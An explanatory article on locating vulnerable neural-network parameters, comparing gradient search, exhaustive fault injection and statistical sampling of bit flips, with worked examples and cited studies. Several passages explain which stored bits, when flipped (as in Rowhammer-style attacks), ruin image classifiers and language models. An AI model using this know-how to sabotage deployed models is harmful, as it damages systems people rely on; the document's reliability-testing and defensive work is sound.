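# Gradient-based search for vulnerable neural network parameters and its cost compared with exhaustive testing

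## What is a vulnerable parameter?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. What it computes depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Most parameters are weights, multipliers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects the next. A small image classifier may have twenty thousand parameters, and a large language model has billions. Many of these can change with no visible effect on the output, but changing just one of the others may make the network no more accurate than random guessing. A parameter is vulnerable if some permitted change to it alone causes large damage. Many researchers call this a "critical parameter". Researchers must define which changes are permitted and how much damage counts as large, and much in this field depends on those definitions.

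One reason to look for such parameters is that computer memory sometimes fails by chance. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 NVIDIA graphics processors, the kind of chip that runs most large networks, for 855 days. Circuits in these chips repair a single wrong bit (a stored binary digit, 0 or 1). They can detect double errors but not repair them, and these were rare. Most errors that get through have little effect. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random bit errors across a small language model, OPT-125M, left it close to normal in most of 500 trials but wrecked its predictions in 26.

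Attackers can also cause errors on purpose. One method is Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by heavily accessing a neighbouring row. *GPUHammer* used it on an NVIDIA graphics card to cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%. A defender who knows which parameters are vulnerable can protect only those, whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports that protecting a small fraction of the bits that store the weights' plus or minus signs is a practical defence against the flips it studies.

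### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, and multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂. (Real networks add up many such products and apply a non-linear function between layers.) If the input is 2, a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 and then 3 × 1 = 3. The correct answer is 2, so the network is off by 1. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on given data, with higher values being worse. Here it is the squared error, (3 − 2)² = 1. Classifiers and language models commonly use cross-entropy instead, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the right answer.

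The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes very slightly. The backward pass calculates it by working from the loss back towards the input:

- The loss rises at a rate of 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 per unit of output.
- The output is w₂ times the intermediate value 1, so the gradient for w₂ is 2 × 1 = 2.
- The intermediate value acts on the output through w₂ = 3, and w₁ acts on the intermediate value through the input 2, so the gradient for w₁ is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

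This matches a direct calculation, in which raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 increases the loss from 1 to about 1.012. That increase is about 12 times the change in the weight.

Nudging each of the two weights in turn would have given the same figures with little effort, but doing so for billions of weights would take a great deal of computation. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that the backward pass avoids this, because one forward and one backward pass yield the gradients for all the parameters, with computation comparable to that of the forward pass.

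Training uses the gradient to bring the loss down. In gradient descent, each parameter takes a small step against its own gradient:

new w = w − α × gradient

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With α = 0.01 the two weights become 0.38 and 2.98, the output falls to about 2.26, and the loss drops from 1 to 0.07. Someone looking for harmful changes wants the reverse and only has to swap the minus for a plus. The weights then become 0.62 and 3.02, the output 3.74 and the loss 3.04. Climbing the loss is the same calculation as gradient descent on the negative of the loss, so the software that trains networks also serves to search for damage.

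Squared error cannot fall below zero, but large enough weights can make it arbitrarily high. The "worst change" is therefore undefined until the tester specifies which changes count.

### Which changes count

Researchers mostly study deletions, bit flips and small shifts of many weights at once.

Deleting a parameter means setting it to zero. Engineers delete weights to make networks smaller, and most deletions do little harm. Apple's *The Super Weight* reports the best-known exception. Deleting one particular weight from the language model Llama-7B stops it from producing meaningful text, while deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than that one, does only marginal harm. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on other models. When they zeroed the known "super weights"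 of OLMo-1B, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. But a large weight is not necessarily vulnerable. When they chose weights by size alone in five further models, deleting them had no measurable effect.

A bit flip changes one stored binary digit of a parameter from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The tester cannot choose the new value freely, because the storage format determines what each flip produces. A 32-bit parameter has 32 possible single flips, which change its value by amounts ranging from trivial to enormous.

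In a small bounded shift, every weight may move, but the shift as a whole must stay within a limit. If θ stands for all the weights together, δ for the shift and ρ for the limit, the worst case is

the maximum of loss(θ + δ) over all δ no larger than ρ.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method, uses this quantity to look for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst such shift. Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so the method approximates it with one or a few steps up the gradient, as *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) explains. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) limits the shift in each layer in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. One reason is that in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, yet a fixed limit would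 treat the original and rescaled networks differently.

### How a computer stores a weight

The standard 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, 8 bits hold the exponent, and 23 bits hold the mantissa, the figure in front of the power of two. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so −3 becomes 124, or `01111100` in binary. Flipping the top bit gives `11111100`, which is 252, and subtracting 127 leaves an exponent of 125. A weight of 0.15625 therefore becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, roughly 5 followed by 37 zeros. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead would change the weight by about 0.000000015.

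Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, and any weight in this range has a 0 in that top exponent position. Flipping the 0 to 1 produces a number so large that it dominates the rest of the forward pass, which is how one flip can ruin most of the networks that Hong and colleagues tested. The opposite flip only shrinks a weight. In the two-weight network, w₂ = 3 already has a 1 there, and flipping it leaves a number so close to zero that the weight is effectively deleted. Hong and colleagues counted the damaging flips in five networks by direction, and all of them went from 0 to 1.

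They also argued that flipping the sign bit cannot do severe damage, because it changes a typical weight by at most two. That claim looks too strong, since Galil and colleagues removed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by flipping two well-chosen sign bits. They also found that exponent flips can do even more damage in language models, so which bits matter most depends on the kind of network.

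Many language models now use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that shortens the mantissa but keeps all 8 exponent bits, so flipping an exponent bit is as dangerous as in the 32-bit format. Quantised networks instead store parameters as small integers, often of 8 bits, in two's complement, where the lower seven bits count 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit counts −128. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 85, which is stored as `01010101`, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. Flipping the top bit gives `11010101`, which is 85 − 128 = −43.

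The network converts the integer to a weight by multiplying it by a step size, chosen so that the largest weight in the layer corresponds to 127. If that largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and the flip changes the weight from 0.85 to −0.43. A single flip changes the integer by at most 128, so it can change a weight by at most slightly more than the size of the largest weight in its layer. Quantisation therefore prevents extremely large values, but it does not make a network safe, because a wrong value of ordinary size in certain weights can still change what the network does.

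### How to measure the damage

The usual measure is the relative accuracy drop, the share of the original accuracy that a change destroys:

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

Hong and colleagues count a parameter as vulnerable if at least one of its bits, when flipped, causes a relative accuracy drop above 0.1. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, for example, has a relative drop of 0.25. The cut-off is a convention, and a higher one would yield fewer vulnerable parameters in the same network.

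The measure is still used for language models, but it has a weakness there. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, flipped one bit at a time in 8-bit versions of several models, restoring the original weights before each new flip. One selection method gave them 64 bits to flip in Llama-2-7B. Of these flips, 61 each raised the model's perplexity from about 8 to over 1,000, which effectively ruins the model, yet all but one of the 64 produced a relative accuracy drop below 0.5. This is probably because the test consists of four-option questions, on which the intact model scores 47.1%. A model reduced to guessing would still score about 25%, a relative drop of only 0.47. Mistral-7B starts at 64.1%, so guessing would produce a relative drop of 0.61, and 62 of the 64 flips that the same method selected for this model reached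 0.5 or more.

A model's behaviour can also change with little loss of accuracy. With another selection method, at least 14 of 64 flips made Llama-2-7B give the same answer to more than half of the questions but reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth. Accuracy alone can therefore understate damage, and for language models it is safer to consider perplexity as well.

Accuracy is also poorly suited to gradient-based search. It counts correct answers, and a very slight change to a weight usually leaves that count unchanged, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. The loss changes smoothly, so researchers search for weight changes that increase it and often report the drop in accuracy afterwards, assuming that accuracy falls as the loss rises.

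### Sensitivity, the worst single change and the worst combination

A parameter's sensitivity to a tiny change is easily confused with the damage done by the worst permitted change to it, and with the damage done by the worst combination of changes. The two-weight network is enough to show that these three quantities differ.

| Change | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Delete w₁ | 0 | 4 |
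| Delete w₂ | 0 | 4 |
| Flip the sign of w₁ | −3 | 25 |
| Flip the sign of w₂ | −3 | 25 |
| Flip both signs | 3 | 1 |

The gradient measures sensitivity, and by that measure w₁, with a gradient of 12, matters six times as much as w₂, with a gradient of 2. Yet deleting w₁ does the same damage as deleting w₂, and flipping the sign of w₁ does the same damage as flipping the sign of w₂. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the weight's current value. Deletions and bit flips often change that value by a large amount, and the slope may not stay the same over the whole change.

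Whether a parameter is vulnerable depends on the worst permitted change to it, not on its sensitivity. If only deletion is permitted, the worst damage in this network is a loss of 4 for each weight. Permitting sign flips as well raises the loss for the same weights to 25. A claim that a network has few vulnerable parameters therefore means little without a list of the changes the researchers allowed.

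Flipping both signs in the toy network does no harm, because the second flip undoes the first. Galil and colleagues saw a partial version of this effect in real image networks, where two sign flips within one filter (a small grid of weights that picks out a pattern such as an edge) often did less damage than one.

Changes can also reinforce each other. Suppose each weight may rise or fall by at most 0.1. Raising w₁ alone lifts the loss from 1 to 2.56, and raising w₂ alone lifts it to 1.21, increases of 1.56 and 0.21. Raising both lifts the loss to about 2.96, an increase of 1.96, which is more than the sum of the two separate increases. Measuring the damage from each change alone is therefore not enough to find the worst-case perturbation, which is the permitted change to one or more parameters that causes the most damage.

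## What would it cost to test every parameter?

The most direct way to find vulnerable parameters is to make every permitted change, one at a time, and measure the damage. This is exhaustive testing, which engineers who study memory errors call exhaustive fault injection. For bit flips, the tester first runs the intact network on validation data (examples held back from training) and records its accuracy or loss. The rest is a loop:

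1. Flip one bit of one parameter.
2. Run the changed network on the same data.
3. Record the damage.
4. Restore the bit, so that the next test starts from the intact network.
5. Go on to the next bit, until none is left.

The cost of the whole loop is

total cost = parameters × bits per parameter × cost of one evaluation

where one evaluation means running all the validation data through the network. The two-weight network, with 32-bit weights and a single input, needs 2 × 32 = 64 evaluations. An image classifier with 21,840 parameters needs 698,880, and if the validation set holds 10,000 images, that comes to about 7 billion image classifications. If deletion is the only permitted change, the middle factor is 1. A small shift can take any value within its limit, so exhaustive testing only makes sense for changes that a tester can list.

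The computation needed to test every parameter grows faster than the network does. Most language models use every weight to process every word, so doubling the number of weights about doubles the computation for each test. It also doubles the number of tests, which makes the total computation about four times as high.

The tester can save some computation without losing accuracy. A flip in one layer leaves the results of all earlier layers unchanged, so the tester can store those results and rerun the network only from that layer onward. If each layer takes about the same amount of computation, this saves roughly half the work, averaged across layers. The tests are also independent, so running them on many machines shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

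### The first large study

In 2019, Hong and colleagues set out to test 19 image classifiers in this way: eight for the handwritten digits of MNIST, six for the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, and five for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They tested every bit of every parameter on the whole validation set only for the eight MNIST models, which had 21,840 to 85,670 parameters. They estimated that a complete test of the largest ImageNet model, VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, would take about 942 days on their computing cluster, or about 0.6 seconds per parameter.

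Even that estimate is probably too low. Each parameter has 32 bits and the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so testing every bit on every image in 0.6 seconds per parameter would mean classifying about 2.7 million images a second. The cluster had 80 graphics processors, each able to run VGG16 on roughly a hundred images a second at best. Even with the ordinary processors in its 488 machines, it would have been more than a hundred times too slow. The 942-day figure is probably for a reduced test.

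Hong and colleagues therefore took shortcuts with the CIFAR10 and ImageNet models. They measured accuracy on a random tenth of the validation images, which cuts the computation for each test tenfold but makes the result less exact. ResNet-50, for example, scored 76.1% on the full set and 69.8% on the sample with no bits changed. A parameter whose damage is close to the 10% threshold can fall on either side of it, depending on which images are sampled.

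They also tested fewer bits. Almost all of the serious damage in the MNIST models had come from the exponent bits, so they flipped only the 8 exponent bits in the CIFAR10 models and only the top exponent bit in the ImageNet models. This cuts the work by a factor of 4 for CIFAR10 and 32 for ImageNet. It also misses any damage that the other bits can do, so the resulting counts are minimums. For example, they skipped the sign bit, even though sign flips can ruin ResNet-50.

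In the ImageNet models, they tested only 20,000 randomly chosen parameters at a time and averaged the results of five samples. A random sample can estimate the share of vulnerable parameters well, but it cannot identify the vulnerable ones outside the sample. In VGG16, each sample covered about one parameter in 7,000, so it almost certainly missed the network's most damaging parameter. Together, the three shortcuts reduced the work for VGG16 by a factor of about 440,000.

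### How many parameters were vulnerable

In most of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of parameters were vulnerable at the 10% threshold. The complete and shortened tests gave similar shares, which is some evidence that the shortcuts did not distort the overall results. Doubling the width of every layer in a model barely changed the share.

The share is close to half because of ReLU, the function these networks apply between layers, which replaces every negative value with zero. A flip that makes a positive weight enormous usually produces an enormous positive value, which passes through ReLU and dominates the rest of the calculation. If the weight is negative, the enormous value is usually negative too, and ReLU sets it to zero. When Hong and colleagues checked this by training one MNIST model with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to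 99%.

The share of parameters that are vulnerable also depends on their storage format. When Hong and colleagues quantised the parameters of an MNIST model, the share fell from about 50% to 1–2%.

In the 32-bit version of VGG16, flipping the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen parameter causes serious damage about 42% of the time, so anyone who only wants an example of a vulnerable parameter can find one in a few random tries. A guided search becomes useful when vulnerable parameters are rare, as in quantised networks, or when the tester wants the most vulnerable one.

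### Larger complete tests

A few groups have since tested larger networks completely. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) tested every weight of two CIFAR10 classifiers on one consumer graphics card, using 10,000 images for each change. Testing took about 37 days for ResNet-20, which has 268,346 weights, and about 54 days for MobileNetV2, which has 2.2 million.

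They modelled permanent faults, in which a memory cell is stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, so they counted two faults per bit, for a total of 17.2 million in ResNet-20 and 141 million in MobileNetV2. One of the two always matches the value the cell already holds and changes nothing, so only half of the faults, about 8.6 million and 70.5 million, produce a network that differs from the original.

*An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper by the same group (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues), reports the results of these campaigns. In ResNet-20, 1.16% of faults led to wrong predictions, and in MobileNetV2, 1.11% did. These rates are roughly consistent with the finding that half of all parameters are vulnerable, because they count faults rather than parameters. Each 32-bit weight has 64 possible stuck-at faults, so if half of the weights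 had one harmful fault each, 1 in 128 faults, or 0.8%, would be harmful. The two studies also define harm differently, so the comparison is meaningful only as a rough one.

Exhaustively testing even a tiny network can take effort on specialised hardware. Gongye and Fei, in *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024), flipped each of the roughly 47,000 bits in the compiled file of a quantised MNIST model and ran every damaged version on a real accelerator chip. Some flips froze the device, so they built a separate monitor to restart it automatically. Between a fifth and a quarter of the flips caused a crash, a freeze or a substantial loss of accuracy.

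Gongye and Fei also tested stored numbers that even an exhaustive test of the weights would miss. A quantised network stores scaling factors, which convert its integer results back to the right range, and they found that one flip in a scaling factor could reduce the model to random guessing. A single flip can change a quantised weight only by a limited amount, but that limit doesn't protect the network from a flip in a scaling factor, because a scaling factor affects many results at once.

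In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) ran the largest complete campaign from that year in this group of studies. They tested the activations of ResNet8, a small CIFAR10 classifier, rather than its weights. Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes from each input. The campaign covered 9,437,184 single-bit changes (32 bits for each of 294,912 values) and used 5,000 images. A smaller campaign of 740,354 changes on the same network took 7 hours and 13 minutes on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, the complete campaign would take nearly four days.

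| Complete test | Single changes | Inputs used |
|---|---|---|
| Gongye and Fei, MNIST model file | about 47,000 | 10,000 |
| Hong and colleagues, largest MNIST model | 2.7 million | 10,000 |
| Bires and colleagues, ResNet8 activations | 9.4 million | 5,000 |
| Ruospo and colleagues, ResNet-20 | 17.2 million | 10,000 |
| Ruospo and colleagues, MobileNetV2 | 141 million | 10,000 |

Faster processors have not made such tests routine. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) still describes the ResNet-20 test as impractical and puts its running time at months. Larger networks take longer to test. Bires and colleagues took almost 101 hours on an H100 to test 310,446 weight flips in DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier with about 5 million parameters, or about 1.2 seconds per flip. Flipping all of the network's roughly 160 million bits at that speed would take around six years.

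Exhaustive testing is infeasible for language models. A model with 7 billion parameters in a 16-bit format has 112 billion bits. At one second per evaluation, which is optimistic for any sizeable set of test questions, testing every bit would take about 3,500 years on one machine. *BitHydra* (2025), a study of bit flips in language models, calls such a scan computationally prohibitive. Ruospo and colleagues wrote that a complete test of Google's Switch Transformer, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would take years. At 32 bits per parameter and a thousand evaluations a second, it would take about 1,600 years.

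### Combinations of changes

All of these figures are for one change at a time. The number of ways to choose k bits out of n is

n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)

and it grows extremely fast with k. ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, has about 93.5 million bits when stored with 8 bits per parameter. There are 93.5 million single flips, but about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ pairs. A machine that tested a million pairs every second would need about 140 years for them.

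Larger combinations matter because quantised networks often keep working after any one flip but fail after several. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) reports that 13 well-chosen flips make the 8-bit ResNet-18 collapse. There are about 7 × 10⁹³ ways to choose 13 of its bits. A machine testing a trillion combinations every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁹ of them.

Even very small networks have too many combinations of bits to test exhaustively. A network with 10,240 bits has about 52 million pairs, which could be tested given enough time, but about 179 billion triples.

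A tester also cannot work out the effects of combinations from a complete list of single changes, because changes can cancel or reinforce each other, as they do in the two-weight network. The 13 flips that do the most damage separately may not be the worst 13 to make together, and flips that look harmless alone may belong to the worst combination.

Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, defend testing only single bit flips. They argue that n bits can be faulty or intact in 2ⁿ combinations, too many to test, and cite a finding that tests which catch every single-bit fault also catch the vast majority of multiple-bit faults. This is a reasonable argument for engineers who want to detect chance errors. It does not help much with the worst case, because the worst combination may be one that the tests miss, and because detecting a fault does not show how much damage it does.

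Testing combinations of bit flips can be practical if they are restricted to the same weight. A 16-bit weight has 16 single flips and 120 pairs of flips, so testing every pair within each weight would take only 7.5 times as long as testing every single flip. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) flipped two randomly chosen bits of the same weight in Phi, a small language model. Average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 61.9, compared with 64.0 after single flips. The study left out flips spread over several weights because there are far too many possibilities. A carefully chosen pair could also do much more harm than the random pairs did on average.

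### What a complete test is good for

Exhaustive testing takes a lot of computation, but it produces a true ranking of the single changes from most to least damaging, which no faster method can. Researchers can use this ranking to check how many of the worst changes a faster method finds.

Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, built such rankings for four small quantised networks with between 10,240 and 459,520 weight bits each. Three were candidates for a chip that compresses data from a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The chip must process each input within 25 nanoseconds, so the network has to be tiny, and the intense radiation makes bit flips a real danger. It is practical to test a network of this size completely as part of the design work. Weng and colleagues flipped every weight bit in turn, running the detector networks on 20,000 inputs and the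 fourth network, a CIFAR10 classifier, on 8,313 images.

In the medium-sized detector network, 8,080 of the 12,720 bits increased the error when flipped. Flipping the top bit of each weight caused about 71% of the total damage from all single flips, although these bits made up only a sixth of the network.

The complete ranking also revealed a flaw in BinFI, a faster method. BinFI assumes that within one number, a higher bit always does at least as much harm as a lower one, so it looks for the boundary between harmless and harmful bits by repeatedly halving the range instead of testing each bit. The assumption is mostly right, but in the medium-sized network it caused BinFI to miss 676 of the 8,080 harmful bits. Weng and colleagues could count the misses only because they had already tested every bit.

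A ranking of parameters applies only to the network, data and measure of damage used to produce it. Weng and colleagues counted a bit in the CIFAR10 network as sensitive if flipping it made the network misclassify even one image it had previously classified correctly. The 10% threshold that Hong and colleagues used would give a much shorter list. Retraining also changes the weights, so the tester would have to repeat the tests.

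Network size is a more serious limit. The networks with complete rankings have at most a few million parameters, while the language models that most need a faster search have billions. Researchers can check a fast method against the complete ranking on a small network, but on a large one they can only test changes selected by some other method and see which does the most damage.

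## What can testing a random sample of parameters tell us?

Testing a random sample of changes shows how common harmful changes are, using a small fraction of the computation needed to test them all. The tester draws changes at random from the full list, makes each one in turn, and counts how many cause damage above the chosen threshold. If 120 of 10,000 sampled bit flips cause that much damage, the estimated failure rate is 1.2%.

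Engineers call testing a random sample of possible errors statistical fault injection, and they used it on computer chips before neural networks. In *Statistical Fault Injection*, Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009) complained that researchers who used random samples never stated how confident they could be in their results, and proposed a way to calculate that confidence and the number of tests needed for a given precision.

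### How many tests are enough

The margin of error, e, is the largest acceptable gap between the estimate and the true rate. The confidence level is the share of repeated samples in which the gap would stay within that margin. If a share p of all changes is harmful, the harmful share in a random sample of n changes varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). It falls within t standard deviations of the true rate 95% of the time for t = 1.96, and 99% of the time for t = 2.58. Setting e equal to t standard deviations and solving for n gives

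n = t² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

The tester does not know p beforehand, so the cautious choice is p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample because p(1 − p) is then at its maximum of 0.25. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² = 9,604.

This version treats the list of changes as endless. For a list of N changes, the formula becomes

n = N ÷ (1 + e² × (N − 1) ÷ (t² × p(1 − p)))

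which makes a difference only when the list is short:

| Network | Possible changes | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-weight network, 32-bit | 64 | 64 |
| Smallest MNIST classifier | 698,880 | 9,474 |
| ResNet-20, stuck-at faults | 17.2 million | 9,599 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 112 billion | 9,604 |

A larger network doesn't need a larger sample for the same precision, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. Each test still takes longer on a larger network. At one second per test, 9,604 tests on the 7-billion-parameter model would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, compared with about 3,500 years to test all its bits.

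### What a margin of one point leaves open

A margin of one percentage point is wide when failures are rare. The true failure rate of ResNet-20 in the exhaustive test was 1.16%, so an estimate anywhere from 0.16% to 2.16% would be within the margin. Making the margin ten times narrower requires a hundred times as many tests, as long as the sample remains a small part of the list.

Ruospo and colleagues reduced the number of tests by sampling in rounds and replacing p = 0.5 with the failure rate observed so far. In one run on ResNet-20, they began with 670 random faults and found a failure rate of 1.32%. After 206 more, the estimate was 1.28%, with a margin of just under one percentage point at 99% confidence. Keeping p = 0.5 would have required 16,625 tests. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 percentage points still took about 70,000 tests, and narrowing it to 0.01 took 5.3 million, almost a third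 of the whole list of faults.

A sample drawn from the whole network also gives little information about its parts. The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of finding a failure, which is acceptable for estimating an overall rate but not for comparing layers or bit positions. Of the 16,625 tests for ResNet-20, only 27 would fall in the first layer. Ruospo and colleagues therefore drew a separate sample for each bit position in each layer, which took 4.9 million tests, or 28% of the list. They then cut this to 207,837 by guessing p for each bit position from how much flipping that bit changes a weight on average. For this network, the average margin of error per layer was 0.08 points, well within the target.

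### Grouping values by the effect of a flip

Flipping the same bit can have very different effects on different values. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.15625 into an enormous number but shrinks 3 almost to zero. In September 2026, Bires and colleagues used this fact to reduce the sample further. Their method, TreeFI, has five steps:

1. Record how often each value occurs in each layer. For weights, this means reading the stored parameters. For activations, it means running the network on a set of images.
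2. For each layer and bit position, divide the values into intervals within which a flip moves them by similar amounts. A regression tree, a simple learning method that repeatedly splits a range in two, chooses the boundaries. It needs no damaged runs of the network and produced at most about 15 intervals.
3. Calculate W, the share of the layer's values in each interval.
4. Give each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, which rises with the average distance a flip moves its values. Allocate tests in proportion to W × √(r(1 − r)).
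5. Flip the bit in randomly chosen values from each interval and record how often the network's top prediction changes. Then average the intervals' failure rates, weighting each by W.

Suppose one interval holds 90% of the values and has a risk score of 0.01, and another holds 10% and has a score of 0.5. Multiplying each interval's share of the values by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its risk score, gives about 0.09 and 0.05. Tests are allocated in proportion to these products, so the second interval gets 36% of them. If 40% of the flips tested in the second interval change the prediction and none in the first do, the estimated failure rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. Weighting each result by the interval's share of the values keeps the extra tests in the second interval from inflating the estimate.

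The allocation gives more tests to intervals that are common or hard to estimate, which are not necessarily the most harmful. An interval with a score of 0.99 gets as few tests as an equally common one with a score of 0.01, because the outcome is nearly certain in both cases. This is sensible for estimating a rate, but a tester looking for the worst change would allocate the tests differently.

Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI against their exhaustive test of 9.4 million activation flips in ResNet8. With a target error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, TreeFI needed 34,934 tests, about 270 times fewer than the exhaustive test. It identified the same most vulnerable bits and the same layers with the highest failure rates, and its average errors were within the target. It took 28 minutes, while the earlier sampling method of Ruospo and colleagues took 7 hours and 13 minutes.

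The reductions in testing that Bires and colleagues report are relative to that earlier sampling method, not to exhaustive testing. For activations, TreeFI needed 44.9 times fewer tests on average across five networks, and 72.1 times fewer for DeiT-Small, an image classifier. These figures come from the least conservative of four settings. With the most conservative setting, it needed 5.9 to 15.4 times fewer tests.

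For weights, TreeFI saved an average factor of 11.2 across three networks, two of which Bires and colleagues tested only in part. Weights vary less than activations, so grouping them by value helps less. The evidence for accuracy is also weaker for weights, because the researchers had no exhaustive weight test for comparison. They compared TreeFI only with two other sampling methods, and its average results differed from theirs by less than 0.05 points.

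### Steering the sample towards harm

Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023), in *ISimDL*, had earlier tried to make a random sample contain more harmful faults. They used importance sampling, in which any bit flip can be selected but those that seem important are more likely to be. For weights, they based the selection probabilities on gradients of each layer's output, and they carried the calculation down to each weight's individual bits.

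The experiments covered two image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG11, on two datasets each. The method's precision, the share of selected faults that reduced accuracy by more than a set amount, was up to 15 times that of uniform random sampling and reached 59.4% in fewer than 100 tests. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right bit rather than the right weight. On VGG11, a rule that doubled the odds of selection for each higher bit position did better than the gradient.

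A sample drawn this way overstates the failure rate unless the tester corrects for the unequal odds of selection. It is better suited to finding examples of harmful faults, and it resembles a gradient-based search because the odds come partly from gradients.

### Why a good estimate can miss the worst parameter

Suppose a tester draws 9,604 random bit flips in a model with 8 billion parameters stored in 16 bits, and none is harmful. If a fraction q of all possible flips were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)⁹⁶⁰⁴, which falls to 5% when q is about 3 ÷ 9,604, or 0.03%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of flips are harmful. But the model has 128 billion possible flips, so about 40 million of them could still be harmful.

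When harmful flips are rarer still, a random sample is unlikely to include any. If K of the N possible flips are ruinous, the chance that n random draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − K ÷ N)ⁿ

and for small K ÷ N this reaches 95% at about n = 3N ÷ K. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, found 52 single-bit flips that each pushed the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model below random guessing. If these were the only ones, a 95% chance of hitting one would take about 3 × 128 billion ÷ 52, or 7.4 billion draws. Never drawing the same flip twice reduces this only to 7.2 billion. At one second per test, that is more than 200 years.

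The true number of draws needed is probably lower, because 52 is a minimum count of the ruinous flips. Guo and colleagues tested only 100 candidates and allowed only flips that kept the weight within its layer's normal range. Even if there were a hundred times as many ruinous flips, the test would need 74 million draws, which would take more than two years.

Finding the single worst flip is harder than finding any ruinous one. If the tester samples at random and never repeats a flip, the chance of including the worst one equals the share of all flips tested. A 95% chance therefore requires testing 95% of them, only 5% fewer than exhaustive testing.

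### When a tester needs a search

Random sampling finds a harmful parameter in a few tries when harmful ones are common, as they are in 32-bit image classifiers if exponent-bit flips are included. Even if a tester chooses randomly among all 32 bits of a VGG16 parameter instead of always flipping the top exponent bit, they need only about 230 draws for a 95% chance of finding a harmful parameter.

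The average damage from random bit flips doesn't always show how common ruinous flips are. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, random flips in the weights of three 16-bit language models reduced their average score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by up to five points, from 42.4% to 37.4%. The same average loss could come from every flip doing slight harm or from about one flip in eight reducing the score to zero. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record the result of each flip separately. The paper also reports that certain exponent bits account for most of the severe damage.

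Harmful flips are much rarer when the changed value must stay within a normal range or when the weights are small integers. Thirteen well-chosen flips ruin the 8-bit ResNet-18, but a hundred random ones barely harm it. Even flips selected by a search can be mostly harmless on their own. Wang and colleagues used five selection methods to choose 64 flips each in an 8-bit version of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Of these 320 selections, 315 reduced accuracy by less than a tenth. Guo and colleagues found only two ruinous flips in the 8-bit weights of the Llama model, compared with 52 in the 16-bit version on the same test. If there were no others, a random tester would have to try more than three-quarters of all possible flips for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

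Random testing of 8-bit models takes much less computation when each trial flips many bits at once. *Rotated Robustness* describes 1,000 trials on each of four 8-bit language models, with every weight bit having a 0.03% chance of flipping in each trial. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, each trial flipped about 15.7 million bits, yet only 3.4% of trials raised its perplexity above 100. In the other three models, the share was 0.1% or 0.2%. Liu and Chen, who ran these experiments, traced some failures in a smaller model, OPT-125M, to single flips that could cause the collapse alone.

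These results allow a rough estimate of how many ruinous bits each model has. If one such bit is enough to make a trial fail, a model with K of them fails in about K × 0.0003 of trials. That suggests around 115 ruinous bits in Qwen2.5-7B and about 3 in Llama-2-7B, which failed once in 1,000 trials. Wang and colleagues found 61 ruinous flips in Llama-2-7B, far more than this estimate, probably because the two groups quantised the model differently. Wang and colleagues used one step size for a whole weight matrix, while Liu and Chen used a separate one for each output channel, which usually reduces the largest possible change to a weight.

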